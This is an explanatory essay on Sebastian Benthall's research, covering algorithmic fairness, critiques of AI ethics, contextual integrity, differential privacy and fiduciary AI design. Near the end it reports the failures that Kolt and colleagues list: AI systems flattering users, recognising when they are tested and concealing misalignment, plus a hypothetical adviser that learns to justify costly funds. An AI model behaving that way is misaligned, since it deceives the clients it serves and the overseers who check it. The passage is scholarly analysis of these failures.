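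Other fairness researchers objected to the proposal. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) credits the method with attending to a particular social inequality, but says it would be "a grave error" to replace existing racial categories with inferred, race-like ones. It also says that Benthall and Haynes consider only spatial segregation. This criticism overlooks the version of their method for social networks.

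The four neighbourhoods are one reason to accept the main objection, because a bank with no record of race could not detect the remaining discrimination. Benthall and Haynes partly answer this in their paper, since the test they suggest requires racial labels. A lender could use the inferred groups to make decisions and recorded race to check the results. This seems sensible, but it partly abandons their original aim, because somebody would still have to classify people by race.

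Their approach may also need photographs and information about ancestry, which is awkward for Benthall, who had worried about better surveillance. The conflict between definitions of fairness remains, because the inferred groups will usually have different rates of arrest or default too.

Their more modest advice is sounder. They recommend recording who assigned each racial label in a data set, when and in what circumstances. The labels behind the COMPAS findings came from a county sheriff's office, and people debating the algorithm largely ignored how that office had chosen them.

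### Is AI ethics a distraction?

Benthall went further in a December 2018 Digifesto post, whose title calls the politics of AI ethics "a seductive diversion from fixing our broken capitalist system". As Abebe and colleagues quote the post, he drew on comments by Luke Stark to argue that debates about technology may really be debates about capitalism, but that saying so is impolite because it takes away the urgency, and that novelty gets people's attention. He concluded that the field's focus on engineers and technology companies provides "a moral smokescreen" for deeper problems.

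Four days later, in "Computational institutions", he called AI ethics "an awkward synecdoche for the rise of major corporations" such as Google and Amazon. A synecdoche is a part that stands for a whole. He thought researchers limit the questions they can raise when they talk about technology but mean corporate power.

Abebe and colleagues accept much of this description but defend the strategy. Their main example is Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes automated systems for deciding who gets welfare in Indiana, ranking homeless people for housing in Los Angeles and predicting child abuse in Pennsylvania. Eubanks cares mainly about poverty, but many people who would not read a book about poverty policy will read one about algorithms. The Los Angeles system also informed a city report on homelessness, and funding later increased.

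They concede that the strategy can fail. When a Finnish company paid a prison for inmates to label training data, the technology press covered it as an AI story, although critics pointed out that exploiting prisoners' labour is very old. Neither side measured whether interest in an algorithm leads people to the wider problem or keeps them away from it.

Abebe and colleagues have the better argument on another point, that technology can make some abuses easier, whoever owns it. Moderating huge volumes of violent posts, for instance, readily becomes low-paid and traumatic work. Facebook's advertising tool gave every estate agent who used it a quick way to exclude a racial group. Someone who studied only Facebook's size and profits could easily miss the technology's role.

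### Collective institutions

If the problem is corporate power, better algorithms will not be enough. Benthall worked on alternatives with Jake Goldenfein, a legal scholar at Melbourne Law School. They argued that most data regulation, including privacy law, consumer protection and property rights in data, comes from liberalism and is meant to protect each person's ability to make their own decisions.

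According to the abstract of their Melbourne Law School talk, *Data Science and the need for collective law and ethics*, this approach fails because computer science, psychology, statistics and related fields came during the twentieth century to understand an agent as something that maximises utility. Such an agent picks whatever action scores best on some measure. A company with enough data can come close to this ideal, but its customers cannot. For example, a video site can test a thousand ways to keep people watching, while each viewer has only their own habits to go on.

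Benthall and Goldenfein identify the same problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Purpose of Social Systems*, a poster for their 2021 paper of that name. They say the law still relies on a philosophical account of agency that the scientific account has overtaken. This is also why they expect little from new ethical principles that start from the same philosophy.

Their solution is an "Attention Coop", an organisation that has members rather than users. Members would govern their own information environment and control which data flow in and out. Unlike schemes that pay people for their data, the cooperative would focus on this control rather than money.

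People have a good reason to act collectively, because data about some people reveal things about others. If 10,000 customers let a shop study their purchases, the shop may learn which purchases predict a pregnancy, and can then apply this to a customer who never agreed to the study. Her refusal gives her little protection, but a rule that covers everyone could protect her.

However, the talk's claim that current arrangements "guarantee" the supremacy of companies over individuals is too strong. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 is an ordinary anti-discrimination law. After ProPublica exposed Facebook's advertising tool, the US housing secretary ordered an investigation and Facebook withdrew the feature. Researchers found that advertisers could still discriminate in other ways, but the law had some effect without requiring people to discover which advertisements they had not been shown. This suggests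 that the weakness is in leaving people to protect themselves, and that liberal law can sometimes protect them better.

The cooperative has practical problems too. Members would disagree about what they wanted to see, and a large platform could refuse to deal with them. The poster does not cover what would make the platform cooperate. A government could require it to, or could own some of the infrastructure itself. In *Essential Infrastructures* (Phenomenal World, 2020), written in the first months of the pandemic, Benthall argues for sovereign investment in telecommunications. He begins with how people had come to depend on Zoom, a commercial office tool, for religious services, dates and seeing their families.

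### Fairness research since the essay

Others shared Benthall's criticism. Hu and Green (2018) argued that formal definitions of fairness avoid the social and moral questions that make fairness important. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) reported a wider complaint that companies promote ethics to avoid regulation. He thought the main dispute was over what ethics involves and who gets to define it.

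The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019 and changed its name from FAT* to FAccT after its 2020 meeting. For that meeting, it set up a programme called CRAFT to bring in criticism from artists, activists and scholars in other fields. Its website now has a sponsorship policy, a disclosure of funding sources and statements on human rights and AI warfare. In *From Fair, Accountable, Transparent Technology to a Science of Ethics*, Hope describes a recent meeting in Montreal as the biggest yet, with university and industry researchers, government staff and activists.

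So it would no longer be fair to say the field avoids politics. Benthall's other complaint, that its work mostly helps companies improve their products, is harder to dismiss. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Power Aware Ethics of AI Manifesto*, writes that exposing bias and turning fairness into measurements are now mainstream, but that they "backfire as bug-fixing services to the industry". This is a critic's judgment, and the city bans on facial recognition are evidence against it as a general rule. Measuring how often it is true would require following a large sample of published findings and recording whether the company fixed the product, withdrew it or did nothing.

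## 2017 to 2026: from privacy to AI with legal duties

Technology companies act through software, so a law that restrains them has to give programmers something they can build. Benthall worked on this problem while he was also criticising fairness researchers for not challenging corporate power. He started with privacy law and later turned to AI systems that owe legal duties to the people they serve.

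### Contextual integrity

Benthall started from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's norm-based theory of privacy. The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may flow). *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* gives the example of a family doctor, who may send a patient's medical record to a specialist when the patient requests a referral. The patient's request is the transmission principle. Sending the same record to the patient's employer would break the norm because the recipient is different.

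Many theories equate privacy with secrecy or with personal control over data. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a blocked flow of information is also a violation, for instance if patients cannot tell their doctors about their symptoms. Its default is that established norms are right, but a new flow can be legitimate if it serves the people involved, wider values such as fairness, and the purpose of the context, which in medicine is health.

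That presumption could help the companies that Benthall wants to restrain. Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that if courts adopted the theory as a legal standard, it would systematically favour "data-hungry corporations" over individuals. For instance, a company that has tracked people's locations for ten years can claim that everybody now expects it. A court could reply that the tracking does not serve the purpose of the context, but it would then have to decide what the purpose of, say, a social network is.

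In a 2017 survey of how computer scientists used the theory, Benthall, Seda Gürses and Nissenbaum recognised part of this problem, warning that technology can train users to expect things that conflict with social principles. Most of the researchers surveyed did not use the theory's moral side and justified their designs by security threats, users' expectations or legal compliance, which are easier to specify or measure. The researchers also disagreed about what a context is. Some meant a sphere of social life, such as healthcare, and others meant a situation, such as where the user is standing.

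The survey also found gaps in the theory itself. A phone carries messages to a doctor, a boss and a sister, so it is unclear whose norms its manufacturer should follow. The three authors considered adding a separate context for the operators of such platforms. They also noticed that a theory about flows offers little guidance on data stored on a server for years.

### How data gets its meaning

In his 2018 dissertation, Benthall tried to define information flow precisely. He adopted the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a message carries information about something if a suitably informed observer could learn about it from the message. What the observer can learn depends on the process that produced the message. Benthall represented that process as a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes.

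His example is a teacher, Alice, who privately gives each student a note with their rank in a test. Eve came first and Bob came second. Eve can infer from her own note that Bob came second at best, even though nothing has passed from Bob to her. If Alice had instead drawn a separate random number for each student, Eve would learn nothing about Bob from a "1" on her note.

The dissertation measures this kind of link with mutual information, which is how much, on average, observing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In a class of three where every order is equally likely, Eve's rank gives her log₂3 − log₂2, or about 0.58 bits, of information about Bob's, compared with only 0.05 bits in a class of thirty.

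A rule against sending Bob's information to Eve is therefore ambiguous. Alice has obeyed it if the rule concerns where a message comes from, but broken it if the rule concerns what Eve can learn. In a chapter with Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta, Benthall found both kinds of rule in existing law. The American health privacy law HIPAA defines psychotherapy notes mostly by their origin, as notes a mental health professional makes about a counselling conversation and keeps apart from the rest of the medical record. Software can enforce a rule about these notes by tracking where a file came from. A rule covering any information about a person's mental health is much harder to automate, because a shopping list might reveal such information.

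In his 2019 paper on situated information flow, Benthall concluded that restrictions on transferring data are more precise and enforceable than restrictions on the flow of information. He also argued that a law protecting a category of information must specify who the observers are and what they can reasonably be expected to know already.

This is good advice for anyone writing a rule that a computer must apply, but an enforceable rule can fail to prevent the harm. A rule about origin controls who receives a file, but the recipients can still infer things the file leaves out. For example, HIPAA's definition of psychotherapy notes excludes prescriptions, and someone who learns that a patient takes lithium can probably guess the diagnosis. The dissertation itself reproduces a known result that designers cannot, in general, guarantee that a database's output reveals nothing sensitive to people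 with outside knowledge.

The last part of the dissertation uses game theory to work out what data is worth to the people who hold it. Benthall found that companies trading personal data can benefit at their users' expense, because the users are not a party to the deal. For example, a shop and an insurer can agree on a price for a customer's purchase history without counting the higher premium she will pay. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and externalities are a common reason for regulation. The finding gave his 2017 call to regulate data an economic argument that *Don't Fear the Reaper* had lacked.

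### Adding differential privacy

The 2017 survey had found no computer scientists who combined contextual integrity with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a published result can reveal about any one person. Benthall and Rachel Cummings proposed a way to combine the two in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*.

Let M be an algorithm that adds random noise to its results, and let X and X′ be two databases that differ in one person's entry. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

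Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) is the privacy parameter, and δ is a small allowance that is often zero. When ε is small, the results look almost the same whatever one person's entry contains, so an observer learns little about that person. A smaller ε also makes the results less accurate. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients have some illness, after adding the least Laplace noise (a standard kind) that meets the guarantee with δ at zero.

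| ε | Most that one person's entry can multiply the probability of a result | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 8 | About 3,000 | 0.1 |

Early theorists suggested values like those in the top two rows, and practitioners have preferred values between 1 and 8. Apple faced a backlash when people suspected it of using 42. An error of 10 makes a count useless for a street of twenty people but hardly matters for a city, so the right value depends on what the data is for. Contextual integrity supplies that purpose, which is missing from the mathematics of differential privacy.

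Benthall and Cummings therefore add a sixth parameter, the transmission property, to Nissenbaum's five. It describes what a system technically does to the data, such as adding noise with ε set to 1, while the transmission principle remains a social or legal condition, such as requiring a warrant.

They apply this to the US census, whose figures the states use to redraw electoral districts. Before 2020, the Census Bureau protected people by swapping some individuals or their features before publishing its counts. Its own researchers then showed that a majority of Americans could still be identified from the published figures, and the Bureau switched to differential privacy. The original five parameters are identical under both methods, because the sender, the types of information, the residents described, the public receiving it and the governing law did not change. Only the sixth parameter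 captures what the two sides disagree about in the legal dispute over the change.

The census case is a good argument for the extra parameter, but it doesn't show that the framework can determine the value of ε. The law requires that nobody be identifiable and that the counts be useful for drawing districts. Neither requirement determines whether the Bureau should set ε to 1 or 4. As with the definitions of fairness, the mathematics describes the trade-off, but someone still has to choose. Benthall and Cummings leave the appropriate values to future work. They also admit that many people do not understand differential privacy, so society has few settled norms about it.

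Engineers have since worked on the technical half of the proposal. *PIMENTO* (2026) describes a system that takes privacy norms someone has written in ordinary language and translates them into database queries a computer can execute. The queries determine which data a user may draw on, and the system then applies differential privacy to the answers.

### Designing a fiduciary

Contextual integrity covers what a system may do with information, while *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* covers everything else a system does for its users. Benthall and Shekman wrote it as a guide to building AI for fiduciaries, the legal term for organisations with duties of loyalty and care to the people they serve (their principals). For example, doctors are fiduciaries to their patients, and trustees are fiduciaries to the people whose money they manage.

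The law imposes these duties because a client cannot watch everything an expert does or write a contract that covers every situation. When something unforeseen happens, a court can ask whether the expert acted loyally and carefully.

Most online services rely on consent instead. Few users read the terms they agree to, and Benthall and Shekman point out that AI can make this worse. A system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements may learn to show people whichever screen gets them to agree, even if no designer meant to mislead anyone. Researchers also found that widely used software sold in Europe for recording users' consent collected and shared data even when users had not consented. Benthall and Shekman conclude that a principal's consent is not enough, and that the designer must also try to ensure that consenting is in the principal's interests. This is a practical version of Benthall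 and Goldenfein's complaint that liberal data law leaves people to protect themselves.

Their procedure has six steps, which an automated financial adviser can illustrate.

The designer begins with the context, in this case investment advice, which has a purpose (looking after clients' savings), defined roles and existing rules. The adviser's duties cover only its role, so it should not collect clients' medical records, even to serve them better.

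Next the designer identifies the principals, who are the clients, not the staff who operate the system or the fund companies that would like it to recommend their products. The adviser's owner also has duties to its shareholders. Benthall and Shekman answer that breaking the law would cost shareholders money, so serving them means respecting the duty to clients. This argument holds only if the penalties are large enough. If a breach earns $100 million and carries a one in ten chance of a $500 million fine, the expected fine is $50 million, and a company that cared only about profit might well take the risk.

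Assessing the principals' best interests is the hardest step. The adviser could observe what clients do, ask what they prefer or measure their well-being, but people make mistakes and their answers depend on the wording of the question. They are also often impatient. Suppose a client can spend $1,000 now or invest it and have $2,000 in ten years. If each year of delay makes money worth 10 percent less to her, the $2,000 is worth 2,000 × 0.9¹⁰, or about $697, so she spends the $1,000 now. At 4 percent, it is worth about $1,330, so she invests. Benthall and Shekman suggest that an adviser could learn what a client values and then recommend what she would choose if she were more patient.

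That could help a person who regrets never saving, but a client with a serious illness might make the same choice for good reason. The adviser cannot distinguish the two by their spending alone. Benthall and Shekman accept the general point, citing proofs that many goals can explain the same behaviour.

The law sometimes makes this step easier. Under the prudent investor rule, American trustees serve their principals by following modern portfolio theory, which seeks the best return for a given level of risk. A system can calculate that without guessing at anyone's psychology, but only because the rule ignores some of what people want. If a principal objects to owning certain shares for political reasons, the trustee does not necessarily have to sell them.

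When a system has many clients, the designer must also combine their interests. If everyone wants to sell the same thinly traded fund, those who sell first get a better price. Voting theorists have proved that no method of combining preferences has every property one would want, so Benthall and Shekman turn to the legal duty of impartiality. It allows a fiduciary to treat principals unequally, as long as the reason isn't self-interest or favouritism.

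Loyalty then requires the system to pursue the interests the designer has identified. Suppose two funds hold the same shares and grow by 5 percent a year before fees. One charges 0.1 percent a year, and the other charges 1 percent and pays the adviser's owner a commission. After thirty years, $100,000 becomes about $420,000 in the cheap fund and $324,000 in the expensive one. An adviser that needs only consent could recommend the expensive fund to anyone who had ticked a box about commissions, but a loyal one should recommend the cheap fund. Narrower duties, such as disclosing conflicts of interest, support the duty of loyalty, and an auditor can check them more easily than "best interests".

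The last step is care, which means being properly informed before acting. Benthall and Shekman focus on the prior, which is what a system assumes when it has little data. Suppose 80 percent of past clients could cope with a large loss, so the odds that a new client can are 4 to 1. She has an unusual job, and her answers are only 1.1 times as likely to come from someone who can cope as from someone who can't. The odds rise to 4.4 to 1, or 81 percent, but nearly all of that confidence comes from data about other people. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall had argued that a machine has no intelligent way to improve its own prior. He and Shekman treat choosing it carefully as a legal responsibility of the people who build the machine.

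Benthall and Shekman call the procedure "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for obeying the law, because the law is unsettled and courts judge conduct after the event. They list their neglect of more humanistic methods as a limitation, and leave open whether principals should help work out what their own best interests are. That is a large omission from the co-author of the Attention Coop, whose members were supposed to govern themselves, whereas a fiduciary system protects its clients without giving them any power over it.

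They are less cautious when they write that fiduciary AI is sufficient for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Their own footnote about an AI that runs a corporation suggests otherwise. They consider such an AI particularly risky because it would combine sweeping power with a narrow goal. It could serve its shareholders faithfully without protecting everybody else, so a great deal depends on whom the law names as principals.

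### Law as a standard for AI

Few AI systems have such duties today. More than a decade ago, the legal scholars Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that digital platforms should be "information fiduciaries" to their users. Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the idea shaped academic debate but never took hold in law, though Marks does not think fiduciary thinking was the mistake. The financial adviser has a clearer legal basis, because investment advice already carries fiduciary duties. The data intermediaries that manage people's data rights in the European Union also have one, since the Data Governance Act of 2022 requires them to act in those people's best interests.

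Benthall's later publications include a 2025 paper with Madiha Zahrah Choksi and Ilan Mandel at FAccT, the fairness conference he had criticised in 2018, and another that year with Andrew Clark, according to rankdblp's *Sebastian Benthall*. A much larger group has taken up the idea of designing AI around law. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey three ways to do this: have AI systems obey legal rules, adapt lawyers' methods of interpretation to help AI systems handle unclear instructions, and borrow legal structures such as the relationship between agent and principal. Benthall and Shekman's work fits the third approach best, though it also draws on the first.

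The main attraction of law is its legitimacy. Companies now write most of the rules their AI systems follow, with little public input, while legislatures in democracies are at least accountable to voters. Benthall had the same worry about who makes the choices in fairness research. But Kolt and colleagues treat law only as a "lower bound". An adviser could obey every law and still be useless, and some laws are bad.

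Designers would also have to decide which country's law applies when the client, the company and the servers are in different places. Legal ideas such as criminal intent may not suit a machine. Marks describes a proposal by Balkin and Ian Ayres to judge AI by objective standards instead of intent, including fiduciary standards where AI does a fiduciary's job. Kolt and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others to change the law to place obligations on AI systems themselves.

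Legal duties do not by themselves make an AI system comply. Kolt and colleagues separate the question of what standard AI should meet from the technical problem of getting AI to meet it, and they list many technical failures. AI systems tell users what they want to hear, recognise when somebody is testing them and sometimes conceal their misalignment. If a company trains an AI financial adviser by rewarding recommendations that its compliance staff approve, the result might be an adviser that is loyal to clients, or one that writes persuasive justifications for an expensive fund. Benthall and Shekman suggest that the duty of care may come to require companies to prevent this kind of error. That would give a company a reason to solve the technical problem, and clients a way to claim damages if the company fails.

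A different objection is that turning law into software damages the law. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt uses "computational law" to mean law that works through code or data instead of written text. Elsewhere, she concludes that computational law has no future in constitutional democracies. In her view, the rule of law is more than a system of abstract rules from which a machine could derive answers, and treating it as one makes law an instrument of whoever enacts or deploys it.

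This counts against parts of Benthall's dissertation, which aimed to automate the enforcement of privacy policies. A program that blocks a file because of its origin will also block it in an emergency, unless someone anticipated that emergency. The objection applies less to his work with Shekman, which leaves the final judgment to a court. The client who lost $96,000 in the expensive fund can still argue that the adviser was disloyal, even if its software passed every check. To win, she would probably need records of how the system chose the fund. Keeping such records is one of the few duties in Benthall and Shekman's scheme that a programmer could implement today.
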